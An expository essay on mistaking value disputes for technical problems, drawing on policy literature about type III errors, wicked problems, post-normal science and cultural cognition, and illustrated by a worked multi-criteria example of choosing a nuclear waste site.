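# Treating value-contested policy problems as if they were technical ones

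## What does it mean to treat a value dispute as a technical problem?

To treat a value dispute as a technical problem is to handle a question that experts cannot settle as if it were one they could. The two kinds of question can look alike. A public works department that has to pave a road needs to know the traffic, the soil and the budget. Engineers have standard methods for turning those figures into a surface that lasts, and hardly anyone objects to the aim. A ministry that has to decide who must live beside a store of nuclear waste also needs engineers, and their work is difficult. But even if they did it perfectly, people in the chosen district could accept every figure and still ask why the burden should fall on them, whether the rest of the country may impose it, and what anyone owes to the people who will live there in a thousand years.

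Scholars of public policy call it a type III error to treat a value dispute as a technical problem, meaning that it solves the wrong problem, however well. Their account of the error starts by defining what a problem is.

A policy problem is usually defined as a gap between how things are and how they ought to be. Hoppe (2011), in *The social and political construction of public policy problems*, points out that anyone who states a problem therefore connects a set of facts to a standard, and that an opponent can attack either. The opponent may argue that the facts are false or partial, or that the standard is unjust or leaves out something that matters, or may accept both but deny that one has any bearing on the other. Statistical tables in a ministry's report tend to hide the standard because they look like plain description, yet somebody had to judge that the numbers were bad. The standard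 can be in dispute even where the science is good. For example, a public health officer trying to prevent HIV has to weigh a patient's liberty against everyone else's safety, and both claims have a basis in constitutional law.

### Four kinds of policy problem

Hoppe sorts problems into a grid of four types, based on knowledge uncertainty and value disagreement. Knowledge uncertainty is doubt about facts, causes or the effects of an action. Value disagreement is conflict about which ends, rights or interests matter and how much. Hoppe developed the scheme partly with Matthijs Hisschemöller, but he credits the grid itself to Thompson and Tuden, who used it in 1959 to link styles of decision to types of organisation. He takes its later spread through business management and technology studies as a sign that it is sound.

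| | People largely agree on values | People disagree on values |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge is reliable** | Structured problem: building roads | Moderately structured problem: abortion |
| **Knowledge is uncertain** | Moderately structured problem: traffic safety | Unstructured problem: nuclear power plants |

A structured problem is like a jigsaw puzzle. It may have many pieces, but they are all in the box and fit together in only one way. Examples include building roads and providing clean water and sewers, which governments mostly leave to professionals to handle routinely.

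People agree that traffic crashes should be prevented, but they are unsure which measures would work. Hoppe observes that problems of this sort lead to arguments about what research to commission, who should pay for measures that might not work, and who carries the risk if they fail. Abortion in the Netherlands was the opposite case. Doctors already had a new and fully safe technique by the time the issue reached the political agenda, but politicians argued about whether abortion was permissible at all, and later about the conditions and what consultation should come before it. More clinical research would have done little to resolve either argument.

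In an unstructured problem, people disagree about both what is relevant to the problem and what a solution would look like, and each attempt to solve it tends to start a new dispute. Nuclear power plants in the Netherlands were such a problem in the 1980s.

Hoppe presents the four types in this table as simplifications. Different people may place the same situation in different cells, and a problem can move from one cell to another. Road building is a stock example of a structured problem, yet Hoppe classes car mobility as unstructured because the side effects of an established technology undid an old agreement. Agreement can also be local. In the Amsterdam city government of the late 1980s, he reports, the consensus behind preferential treatment for women was so strong that a critic who called it discrimination would have lost both politically and in court. So "structured" describes how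 much the people concerned agree and reliably know at a given time and place, rather than the subject matter.

Much of this vocabulary goes back to two papers from 1973. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, asked what a problem must have before a computer program can work on it. The first of his six requirements is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. An architect designing an original house has no such test at the start, and Simon argued that even chess lacks one in practice, because a program has to replace "the best move" with an approximate score. He concluded that no real boundary separates well-structured from ill-structured problems, and that problems become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, wrote about planners, who serve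 a public that wants incompatible things. They argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity, so an "optimal solution" to a social problem makes no sense without severe qualifications. They called such problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of mathematics and engineering. A problem can be ill structured in Simon's sense without any conflict between people, as when an architect designs a house for a single easy-going client.

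"Wicked" has since become the popular word, but it has the drawback of suggesting that some problems are intractable by nature. Hoppe and Turnbull, in *The politicality of problem structuring*, reject that idea because the same interconnected issues may look unstructured now and structured later, as knowledge, agreement and power shift.

### The error of the third kind

The phrase "error of the third kind" came to policy analysis from statistics. In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957) defined it as "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". He worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, and his examples come from everyday work advising scientists.

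In one of them, an engineer studying corrosion brought a statistician a list of nineteen particle sizes. He said his method could not detect particles smaller than 0.7 units and asked how to estimate the mean and variance of the whole population. The statistician was busy and handed him a reprint on samples with one end cut off. That was the correct reference for the question as the engineer had put it, but the list was not a sample. The engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and measured what percentage exceeded each of a series of sizes. The timing of his readings fixed those sizes in advance. The percentages were the real data, and they required a different method. The two men discovered this only because one of the engineer's results fell far outside the range of a table in the reprint.

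Kimball blamed poor communication and recommended patient questioning. That seems right for his cases, because the engineer and the statistician wanted the same thing and only needed to find out what it was. Questioning is less certain to help in a policy dispute, where opponents may understand each other very well and still want different things.

Howard Raiffa, a Harvard economist, discussed the error of the third kind, solving the wrong problem, in his 1968 lectures on decision analysis and admitted to having once made it himself. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, then defined the error as a probability: how likely it is that someone has worked out a solution to the wrong problem instead of the right one. They described a problem in several basic ways, examined how the value of a given state of affairs changes between descriptions,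 and showed that the error itself can be written as a constrained maximization problem. This works if somebody can supply the descriptions and the values. The parties to a value dispute disagree about both, so the probability is probably more useful as a way of thinking than as something to measure.

The familiar errors of statistical testing concern a question that someone has already chosen. Suppose geologists test the hypothesis that water leaving a proposed waste store will stay below the legal limit for radiation:

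- They commit a type I error if they reject the hypothesis although it is true, and so condemn a sound site.
- They commit a type II error if they fail to reject it although it is false, and so pass a leaking one.
- They commit a type III error if their finding about the water is correct, but what divides the district is whether the state may put the store there against the residents' will.

Better instruments and more boreholes reduce the risk of the first two errors but not the third. Adams and Hester (2013), in *Accounting for Errors When Using Systems Approaches*, describe the errors as serial: people formulate a problem, then analyse it, then act, and a failure at any stage spoils the result. If, to use invented numbers, the geologists have a 50 per cent chance of having the wrong problem and a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake in their analysis, their chance of reaching the right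 answer to the right problem is 0.50 × 0.95, or about 48 per cent. Cutting the analytical mistakes to 1 per cent raises that chance only to 0.50 × 0.99, a little under 50 per cent, whereas halving the chance of having the wrong problem instead raises it to 0.75 × 0.95, about 71 per cent. Analysts can calculate their type I and type II risks by standard procedures. They have no comparable procedure for the type III risk, which Adams and Hester concede may be difficult to estimate, and this may be one reason why analysts concentrate on the errors they can quantify.

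Statisticians have used "error of the third kind" in other senses. Frederick Mosteller used it in 1948 to mean correctly rejecting a hypothesis for the wrong reason, and Henry Kaiser used it in 1960 to mean detecting a real difference but getting its direction wrong. Statisticians have not generally accepted any one usage, while policy analysts have kept to Kimball's.

Kimball's sense also covers more than the mistake about values. *A New Approach to Risk*, a paper on failures of large engineered systems, applies it to Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Engineers had studied the platform intensely before the disaster and had put technical fixes in place, but the investigators attributed 80 per cent or more of the causes to human, organisational and institutional failings. The analysts had the wrong problem because they had left out some of the facts, a mistake they could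 make without anyone disagreeing about whether the platform should survive. Officials who treat a value dispute as technical instead leave out a disagreement about ends.

### Officials' problems and residents' problems

Calling a problem "wrong" requires some idea of the right one, which is awkward for a theory in which people construct problems rather than find them. Hoppe (2018), in *Rules-of-thumb for problem-structuring policy design*, addresses this by comparing the problem as officials process it with the problem as citizens experience it. If the two never meet, he writes, the public can justifiably accuse policymakers of solving the wrong problem. In terms of the four types, the error occurs when officials process a problem as structured while those affected experience it as unstructured. The ministry looks for the rock formation with the least expected leakage at a tolerable cost,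 while the residents want to know whether anyone has the right to do this to them and whose estimate of the leakage they should believe.

The people on the other side of the mismatch are not always protesters. Hoppe's list includes an agency's own managers and front-line staff. A mismatch is a reason to re-examine the question before improving the answer, but it doesn't prove the officials wrong. Residents can misjudge a risk, and a dispute that seems to be about rights may fade once the facts are clear.

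In *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, Dunn gives a case from Florida, where people worry that the water in the canals is rising faster than expected. An analyst could write the water's height as a linear function of the number of spillways that drain the canals and the level of the pools that receive the water. Written this way, the problem is well structured. But residents disagree about how fast the sea is rising, about paying for the spillways, and about how pure the stored water must be to count as drinkable. The equation has no term for these disagreements, and Dunn thinks regression analysis is unlikely to resolve the matter.

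Now suppose the county announces that, according to the model, it must build forty spillways and there is nothing left to discuss. This is technocratic closure, which means ending a dispute by presenting one answer as what the expert analysis requires, when the answer depends on contested value choices. The model can at best predict what forty spillways would do to the water. Somebody also decided how much dry ground is worth and who should pay for it, and the announcement hides that decision behind the prediction. Hoppe uses a closely related term, "rendering technical". One of his examples is the World Bank, which relied on its claim to expertise to carry out large social development programmes in Indonesia without any democratic mandate. Hoppe and Turnbull distinguish doubts that people resolve through argument and evidence from doubts that the powerful merely suppress.

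Technocratic closure and type III error often occur together, but they are distinct. Analysts who misread a dispute in good faith, publish all their assumptions and leave the choice to an elected council have made a type III error, because they solved the wrong problem, but they have not closed the dispute. Relying on experts does not in itself close a dispute either. If a county said that it values dry ground over low taxes, and that forty spillways come out best in the model given that priority, its opponents would know what to argue against.

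With the canals, the county could also make the opposite mistake and treat a question that evidence can settle as a dispute about values. Gauges can measure how fast the water is rising, so inviting residents to negotiate the rate would be an error of this kind. Dunn counts it as a type III error to apply optimization methods to an ill-structured problem, or to apply methods meant for ill-structured problems to a well-structured one.

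Using the word "wicked" loosely makes it easier to commit the reverse error, treating a technical problem as a value dispute. Hoppe complains that writers on government reform call a problem wicked whenever it crosses departmental boundaries and no single agency can deal with it. By that standard, he notes, putting a man on the moon would have been an extremely wicked problem, and so would drilling for oil at sea. Both are technically and managerially very complex, but in his terms they are structured. The number of agencies involved is a poor guide to whether the people in them disagree about ends.

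## Why can better analysis fail to settle a disagreement about values?

Analysts can predict what each option would do, which settles a dispute if the predictions would change somebody's choice. But better analysis won't help if the parties already accept the predictions, or would make the same choices whatever the predictions were. This can happen even when everyone is competent and honest.

### Three sites and two sets of weights

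Suppose a government has to put a nuclear waste store at one of three sites. Its analysts score each site from 0 to 100 on safety, low cost and fairness, where a high fairness score means that the burden doesn't fall on people who already carry more than their share. To get a single total for each site they also need weights. A weight is the number that says how much one criterion counts against the others in a combined score, and here the three weights add up to 1. A taxpayers' association gives safety 0.5, cost 0.4 and fairness 0.1. A residents' association gives safety 0.4, cost 0.1 and fairness 0.5. (The US Department of Energy scored real candidate sites in a broadly similar way in 1986.)

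| Site | Safety | Low cost | Fairness | Taxpayers' total | Residents' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 20 | 79 | 54 |
| B | 80 | 50 | 80 | 68 | 77 |
| C | 70 | 90 | 40 | 75 | 57 |

The taxpayers' total for A is 0.5 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 79, and the other totals are calculated the same way. The taxpayers choose A and the residents choose B, although both associations used the same scores and neither made an arithmetic mistake.

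The government might respond by paying for a better study of A's safety. Suppose the analysts know only that A's safety score lies between 85 and 95, and a year of drilling would determine it exactly. The taxpayers' total for A would then be between 76.5 and 81.5, above the 75 they give C. The residents' total for A would be between 52 and 56, far below the 77 they give B. Decision analysts measure the value of information by how much they expect it to improve people's choices. No result in this range would change either association's choice, so the study has zero decision value for both. In *Policy Analysis*, a checklist for analysts, Raiffa (1982) recommends asking beforehand whether new data could change the probabilities "enough to alter action", and whether the expected benefit justifies the cost.

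Facts can still change a group's choice. If the drillers found a fault in the rock that lowered A's safety score to 60, the taxpayers' total for A would drop to 64 and they would switch to C. Suppose the chance of such a fault is one in ten, and the score is otherwise 90. Without drilling, the taxpayers choose A and can expect 0.9 × 79 + 0.1 × 64 = 77.5 points. With drilling, they keep A if the rock is sound and switch to C if it isn't, so they can expect 0.9 × 79 + 0.1 × 75 = 78.6. The study is therefore worth 1.1 points to the taxpayers but nothing to the residents, because even a perfect safety score of 100 would raise the residents' total for A only to 58, too low to change their choice. If the drillers did find the fault, the two associations would still disagree, with the taxpayers preferring C and the residents B.

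To see what divides them, it helps to remove their smaller disagreement about safety. Fix the safety weight at 0.45 for everyone and call the fairness weight *f*, which leaves 0.55 − *f* for cost. The totals become:

- A: 84.5 − 60*f*
- B: 63.5 + 30*f*
- C: 81 − 50*f*

A and B tie when 90*f* = 21, or when *f* is about 0.233. A wins if fairness weighs less than that, B wins if it weighs more, and C never comes first. The dispute is about how much fairness should weigh, which no one can find out by drilling.

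Drilling can shift the break-even point a little. If A's safety score were 95, the point would rise to about 0.258, and someone with a fairness weight of 0.24 would switch from B to A. So the study that is useless to both associations could help someone who is nearly undecided. The people who organise and give evidence at hearings are probably not so undecided.

Few people could state a fairness weight to two decimal places, and Raiffa points out that they often don't need to. In his example, a policy stays in contention only if the decision maker would accept a trade-off rate of at least 5.3 to 1. Someone hesitating between 3.5 and 3.7 can reject the policy without choosing between them. An analyst of the three sites could likewise publish the break-even weight, 0.233, instead of naming a single winner. A minister whose fairness weight is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5 would then not need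 a more exact figure. The taxpayers and the residents would still disagree, because their weights are on opposite sides of the break-even point.

### Questions that experts cannot answer as experts

In *Science and Trans-Science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) called questions "trans-scientific" if people can ask them of science but science cannot answer them. One of his examples concerned the radiation that regulators then allowed near nuclear plants, about 170 millirems a year. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate in mice by 0.5 per cent, if the effect is proportional to the dose. Weinberg calculated that biologists would need about eight billion mice to check this directly at the 95 per cent confidence level.

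That is still a question of fact, though answering it would cost too much. Weinberg called a question trans-scientific if the answer would be too expensive to get, if the subject is too variable to predict (as when President Kennedy had to guess what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban crisis), or if the question is about what is valuable. Only the last involves a disagreement about values. The other two involve uncertainty about facts that research cannot remove at a tolerable cost. A letter in reply, printed in the journal *Minerva* and also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, asked him to separate questions that are inherently unanswerable from those that scientists cannot answer yet.

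Weinberg separated the scientific questions from the political one when he discussed a real decision, whether to build a supersonic airliner. He thought scientists could settle whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer. He thought they could only partly settle whether the exhaust would thin the ozone layer, and suggested formal hearings with cross-examination for what remained uncertain. He left politicians to decide whether the aircraft was worth its cost compared with other uses of the money. He mainly asked scientists to say where their science ends, and complained that neither side in the dispute over low doses of radiation had been quite willing to do so.

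Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, proposed the term "post-normal science" for issues where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They classified problems by the uncertainty of the system and the stakes of the decision. When both are low, researchers can apply standard methods. Problems in the middle call for professional judgement, such as a surgeon's or an engineer's, on behalf of a client. When either is high, the problem is post-normal. Their example is coastal cities, which must plan for a rising sea long before the forecasts are firm. They argued that authorities who claim scientific certainty when asking people for sacrifices will fail, because public agreement will depend on what people are committed to.

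Funtowicz and Ravetz distinguished their idea from Weinberg's by saying that the problems he described differ from applied science only in scale or feasibility. That seems a little unfair, since he included questions of value. But they made a new practical proposal, an "extended peer community" in which everyone with a stake in an issue helps to judge the quality of the evidence. They pointed to Lyme disease, where local residents noticed a pattern in vague symptoms before doctors had a name for the illness.

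The Lyme case shows that lay people can improve the facts, but not that reviewing better facts together leads people to agree on values. The taxpayers and the residents could check all nine scores in the table together, agree on them, and still choose different sites. An extended peer community would also have to bargain about *f*, which is politics. Ravetz (2006), in *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*, himself called it an "essentially political idea", and wrote that the theory was approaching obsolescence and needed renewal. He and Funtowicz nevertheless returned to it at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in *Post-Normal Pandemics* (Waltner-Toews, Biggeri and colleagues, 2020), which described science as both more needed than ever and powerless.

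The political scientist Roger Pielke draws a simpler contrast in *Values*, a chapter of his book *The Honest Broker* (2007). He asks readers to imagine that they are in an auditorium with fifty other people when someone shouts that a tornado is coming, and they must decide whether to go down to the basement. Everybody wants to live, so knowing when and where the tornado will arrive and how strong it is will more or less make the decision for them. He then asks readers to imagine the same group deciding whether to permit abortion in their community. No amount of new knowledge would bring the two sides to agree. As Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) summarises the contrast, people facing the tornado use information to evaluate their options, while people arguing about abortion use it to justify choices they have already made.

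Pielke meant the two cases as extremes. Most disputes, including the one over the waste store, contain something of both. How fast water moves through the rock is a tornado question, while whether the state may impose the store on a district that refuses it is closer to an abortion question. He argued that it is dangerous for scientists to treat abortion questions as tornado questions, because this invites people to disguise their political preferences as scientific arguments. In the three-site example, a resident who objects to site A as unfair, but may speak only about safety at the hearing, has a motive to argue that A's safety score should be 60 rather than 90.

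### How more science can sharpen a dispute

Someone in a dispute about values who looks for evidence to support their position will probably find some. Sarewitz (2004) argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* that this is because scientists do their job well. Nature is complicated enough that researchers in different fields can produce sound findings that support different positions. No one can combine all the findings into a complete picture, so someone always has to choose among them. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity".

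In one of Sarewitz's cases, oceanographers designed an experiment to measure global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean. Biologists feared that the noise would harm whales. The US National Research Council could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took its report as permission to go ahead, while the biologists took it as proof that they had been right to object. Sarewitz suspects that scientists' training is linked to how they interpret such findings. He deliberately doesn't say which causes which, since people may take up ecology because they already worry about nature.

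He also argues that uncertainty can grow as more parties join in. Researchers for the US Department of Energy spent over a decade estimating how much water seeps through the rock at Yucca Mountain, the proposed national waste site in Nevada, and put it at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year. Outside reviewers then pushed the department to drill a tunnel. Water at the depth of the proposed store contained traces of Cold War bomb tests, so it had seeped down 300 metres in less than fifty years. Seven outside experts widened the range to between 1 and 30 millimetres a year. Later attempts to repeat the measurement gave inconsistent results.

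This supports a narrower claim than the one in the title of Sarewitz's paper. The tunnel made the site harder to defend, but the earlier agreement may have been wrong, and the site's safety depended on the figure. Anyone who cared about leaks had good reason to want the tunnel.

The climate dispute is even weaker evidence. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (*Slate*, 2010) observed that after twenty years and $25 billion of government-sponsored research on climate change, the political controversy was more bitter than ever. But the article also mentioned partisanship in Congress and a failed summit in Copenhagen, and either could have made the controversy bitter even if the research had no effect. Nobody can observe how the controversy would have developed without the research.

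Sarewitz reports that in many European countries, most people told survey researchers they would not buy genetically modified food even if they knew it to be safe, good for the environment and cheaper than the alternative. Their worries included the motives of multinational companies and the future of European farming. World Trade Organization rules allow countries to restrict trade in such food only on the basis of scientific risk assessment, so people with these worries had to argue about risk. What people tell a survey may differ from what they do in a shop, but the answers suggest that another safety study would not have addressed many respondents' objections.

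Sarewitz contrasts environmental disputes with the US presidential election of 2000, which was decided by the vote in Florida. The final margin was 537 votes, while more than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted because they seemed to show too many choices or none. An unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* found that either candidate could have won, depending on the rule for what makes a ballot valid, so experts could not have settled the result by counting alone, even though a vote count looks like a technical question. The courts ended the matter in 36 days, and most Americans accepted the winner although they still had no agreed count. Sarewitz concludes that environmental disputes, too, need political decisions about values before science can help much. He half-playfully proposes a "quiet period", in which anybody who makes a scientific claim in public debate must also state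 their values and interests.

Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in their *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, replied that this restores the border between facts and values that he had just undermined. They have a point, and it also applies to the three-site table. Values enter through the choice of safety measure too, although the table shows them only in the weights. Suppose A scores 90 when analysts measure safety by the average expected leak, and 60 when they measure it by the worst leak they consider credible. Switching from the first measure to the second would change the taxpayers' preferred site from A to C, even though the analysts had learnt nothing new about the rock.

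### When analysis does bring agreement

People with different values can still agree on what to do, and analysts can sometimes help them. Suppose the engineers find a fourth site, D, which scores 85 on all three criteria. It is slightly less safe than A and slightly more expensive than C, but its total is 85 for both the taxpayers and the residents, so both associations choose it. D comes first for anybody who gives fairness a weight above 0.1, however they divide the rest, so the associations don't have to settle the value of *f*. The taxpayers can support D because it is safe and cheap, and the residents because it is fair.

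Raiffa thought that inventing such options was the greatest contribution analysts could make, and regretted that they so often spent their effort comparing the options they were given. Weinberg had seen a new option ease a dispute over radiation limits. Engineers learnt to build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the rules allowed, and regulators began to lower the limits. Without anyone having to run an experiment on eight billion mice, the argument about the old limit came to matter much less.

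Agreement can also come before the science is finished. Funtowicz and Ravetz cite lead in petrol, which people came to agree was an unacceptable danger to health before the evidence was conclusive. Sarewitz makes a similar point about chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Diplomats were ready to cut them before researchers had answered the main scientific questions, and once the chemical company DuPont invented substitutes, business had its own reason to support a ban. The science was also simpler than usual, because the damage had one main cause. A waste store has no such substitute, and a site like D may not exist.

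Some disputes that seem to be about values are about facts. Raiffa describes two experts who disagree about how much of one air pollutant to accept in exchange for less of another. They may agree on how much illness and death matter and differ only about which pollutant causes more of them, a question research could settle.

A more fundamental objection is that people's values can change as they learn. Jasanoff (2008), in *Speaking Honestly to Power*, her review of Pielke's book for American Scientist, argues that the line between his two kinds of politics keeps shifting. Many choices that once looked like matters of lifestyle or values, she writes, are now constrained by what people know. Biologists have found that skin colour is not associated with significant differences in ability, which removed a supposed justification for discrimination, and climate research has made people less tolerant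 of high-carbon behaviour. She also thinks that experts can sometimes calm a conflict by narrowing the options. In Britain, the Warnock commission of 1984 proposed allowing experiments on human embryos for up to fourteen days, a limit that people on different sides could accept.

Values themselves may not have changed in all of these cases. Somebody who learns that driving harms strangers may condemn it because of a principle they already held, and biology was only one of the things that turned people against racial discrimination. Still, her objection reveals an assumption behind the calculation of the study's value, which held everyone's weights fixed. Suppose the taxpayers visit the district around site A, talk to the people who live there, and come home with a fairness weight of 0.25 instead of 0.1. With safety at 0.45, they would now choose B. The visit would have changed their decision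 without changing any scores, so the standard calculation would have valued it at zero. Weights could also shift the other way if the residents visited a town that had lost its school to pay for a more expensive site.

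## How can one tell whether a dispute is about values or about facts?

Before paying for another study, an official would like to know whether the parties to a dispute disagree about facts, values or both. People rarely say which it is, and some may not know. Four questions help to find out, though each can give a misleading answer.

### Four questions to ask

The most direct test is to ask whether the parties would still disagree if they accepted the same facts. An official can ask each of them what finding would change their mind. If residents near a proposed waste store say they would accept it given good evidence that the rock doesn't leak, a study might help. A study probably won't help if they say that no finding would change their mind because the state has no right to put the store there. Survey researchers asked Europeans a question of this kind, and some said they would refuse genetically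 modified food even if they knew it was safe.

However, people are not very good at answering such questions. A resident asked to suppose that the store is safe may still picture the leak. Someone who hopes for compensation has a reason to say that nothing would change their mind, since that raises the price of their consent. Others name a finding that would satisfy them, then name another when it arrives. It helps to write the answers down beforehand and compare them with what people do later. Even then, the parties may disagree about a fact that nobody thought to list, such as whether the ministry keeps its promises.

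If analysts have scored the options, they can check whether the ranking changes under the weights each party endorses. For the three waste sites, the taxpayers' weights put A first and the residents' weights put B first. If the same site comes first under everyone's weights, as site D would have, the parties can choose it without agreeing on the weights.

A weight means nothing without the scale it applies to. Suppose the analysts rescale each criterion so that the worst of the three sites scores 0 and the best scores 100. If safety keeps its weight of 0.45, the fairness weight at which A and B tie rises from 0.233 to about 0.364. A councillor who says that fairness should count for 0.3 would seem to prefer B on the old scale and A on the new one, although neither the sites nor her opinions have changed. Analysts can avoid this by asking about concrete trades, for example how much extra money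 she would spend to have B's fairness instead of A's. A ranking can also look stable because the table leaves out something that matters to one of the parties. The three-site table has no column for the right to refuse, and a resident who considers that right absolute cannot express it as a weight.

Officials may find what such a table omits by asking each party to complete the sentence "The problem is that ..." and checking whether the answers name the same problem. Hoppe (2017), in *Heuristics for practitioners of policy design*, advises policy designers to look especially for ways of framing an issue that are outside mainstream political debate. He recommends working from three directions: the politicians who want a change, the staff who would have to carry it out, and the citizens who would have to change their behaviour. Officials who talk only to the politicians may hear one view of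 the problem and wrongly assume that everyone shares it.

People can describe a problem in the same words and still disagree about what it is. Hoppe and Turnbull give the example of the United Nations' sustainable development goals, which two coalitions with different priorities both support. One emphasises the goals on poverty, hunger, health, jobs and industry, and the other those on responsible production, climate, and life in the sea and on land. Members of both might well say the problem is "unsustainable development". Conversely, a hydrologist may say the problem is seepage and a lawyer that it is the permit only because they have different jobs. A group may also name whichever problem wins it the most allies, since framing is a way to gain power, as Hoppe points out.

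Finally, one can check whether opposition persists after the stated risk has fallen. Weinberg's reactor engineers in effect ran this test when they cut emissions far below the legal limit. If engineers reduce the expected leakage from a waste store just as sharply and residents' opposition stays the same, the residents may have been objecting to something other than leakage.

Residents who still oppose a store after hearing that it has become safer may simply not believe the new figure. To check, the ministry could present the figure to some residents and a scientist chosen by the residents could present it to others. If opposition fell only in the second group, the obstacle would be distrust of the ministry. A hearing that admits only objections about safety also distorts the result, because people may present other objections as safety concerns, and engineers may then find that no improvement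 is ever enough. Some people also care much more about a small chance of a catastrophe than its probability would suggest, and they can consistently oppose a store even after it becomes ten times safer. A drop in opposition doesn't prove that the dispute was about risk, because people also give up when they are tired or have accepted money.

### When the public fears what experts call safe

These questions are hardest to apply when many people fear a technology that most experts consider safe. The public and the experts seem to disagree about a fact, namely how dangerous the technology is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took roughly that view in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He attributed much public fear to fast, intuitive thinking, which psychologists call System 1. For example, people tend to judge a danger by how easily they can recall an instance of it, so one vivid accident can make a rare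 event seem common. Sunstein wanted to give more power over risk to expert agencies insulated from politics, whose staff would use slow, deliberate reasoning, or System 2, and compare costs with benefits.

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) replied that Cass Sunstein had overlooked people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their idea of a good society, which they call cultural cognition. They distinguish people who favour hierarchy from people who favour equality, and individualists from people who put the community first. Someone who admires private enterprise has a motive to doubt that industry is dangerous, because admitting it would invite restrictions, while someone who blames industry for inequality has a motive to believe it.

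The main evidence Kahan and his co-authors offered was how people divide. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan recalls the argument that Sunstein could not explain why conflicts over climate change, gun control, nuclear power and the HPV vaccine set one part of the public against another, rather than the public against the experts. If fear came only from mental shortcuts that everyone uses, one would expect it to be spread more evenly. Kahan and his co-authors concluded that when an agency overrules public fears in the name of cost-benefit analysis, it also overrules some of the public's values.

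Sunstein replied that when cultural cognition produces beliefs about facts, it is mostly a form of limited rationality. He accepted that officials should not neglect people's values, but wrote that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Kahan and Slovic (2006) argued in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that cultural worldviews pervade experts' risk judgments too, and that officials who are really committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss the public's judgments.

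Sunstein seems right that the origin of a belief doesn't make it true. If a man overestimates the leakage from a waste store because he dislikes the nuclear industry, his estimate is still wrong, and officials shouldn't design the store around it. But he may also have a considered view about how much power that industry should have. An agency can correct his estimate without addressing that view. If it then announces the site with the best ratio of benefits to costs, it has treated the view as part of the error. It would be useful to find out what he would want if he accepted the correct figure.

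Kahan and his co-authors also offered a defence of Sunstein's programme that Sunstein had not made. They argued that risk regulation often becomes a fight over whose vision of society the law endorses, and that cost-benefit analysis may keep the law out of that fight. Kahan suggested on the law blog Balkinization in 2005 that this might be the conclusive defence of Sunstein's book, if there was one. Anyone who makes this defence assumes that the fight is about values and recommends technical language as a way to avoid having it in public.

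### Whom people count as an expert

It would be easier to tell errors of fact from differences of value if everyone agreed on what the experts think. In *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested whether people do. They sampled 1,500 adults in the United States, according to *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, a review of the research. The researchers found a strong correlation between people's cultural values and what they believed most scientists think about climate change, nuclear waste disposal and carrying handguns.

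In the experiment, respondents imagined that a friend was considering a book on one of these issues and wanted to know whether its author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The author had a doctorate from one elite university, taught at another and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers varied only the excerpt from the book, which described the risk as either high or low. When the author called climate change a serious danger, 88 per cent of respondents with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as an expert, but only 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When he called the risk low, the hierarchical individualists were more likely than the other group to accept him. The two groups split in the same direction on nuclear waste.

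If people judge experts this way for years, each side will remember a different set of experts and believe that science supports its view. The researchers used reports by the National Academy of Sciences as their standard for expert consensus, and neither side was more accurate overall. The egalitarian communitarians were closer to the academy's position on climate change but further from it on nuclear waste, because they were less inclined than their opponents to think that scientists consider deep burial safe.

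*Public Perceptions of Expert Credibility on Policy Issues* (Lachapelle, Montpetit and Gauvin, 2014) reports a similar experiment with 1,507 adults in Quebec, on climate change, shale gas, mobile phones and wind farms. Respondents also judged an expert's credibility partly by whether the expert's framing of the issue fitted their own worldview, although the researchers found limits to the effect.

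These results don't show that values directly distort people's judgment of experts, because reasonable people with different prior beliefs would also disagree about whom to trust. Suppose two readers both think there is an 80 per cent chance that an author with such credentials is competent. They assume that competent authors are right nine times out of ten and incompetent ones half the time. One reader is 90 per cent sure that a waste store would be dangerous, and the other is 90 per cent sure that it would be safe. Both then read the author's claim that it is safe. By the rules of probability, the first reader should now think there is a 59 per cent chance that the author is competent, and the second an 87 per cent chance. Neither reader used their values to reach these figures, although their values, like the newspapers they read, may have shaped their prior beliefs.

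Critics have also questioned the research's concepts. According to *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication*, their main complaint is that the theory never clearly defines culture and confuses it with values, worldviews and political ideology. If the questionnaire mostly measures which party people support, the correlation may show only that supporters of different parties believe different things.

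Other researchers have tested what happens when people learn how many scientists agree. If people filter all information of this kind through their values, telling them about a consensus should leave them as divided as before or divide them further. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* and found little or no support for that prediction. One study had found that a consensus message backfired among Americans who strongly believed in free markets, but the same researchers did not find the effect again in a larger American sample. Van der Linden and his co-authors were defending their own theory against Kahan's criticism, so they were not neutral.

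In their own replication, which had 6,301 participants, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change shifted people's views of what scientists think a good deal, but their views about the climate only a little. Those who read it raised their estimate of the share of scientists who agree by about 17 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point in the control group. Their belief that humans cause global warming rose by 0.27 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.07 in the control group.

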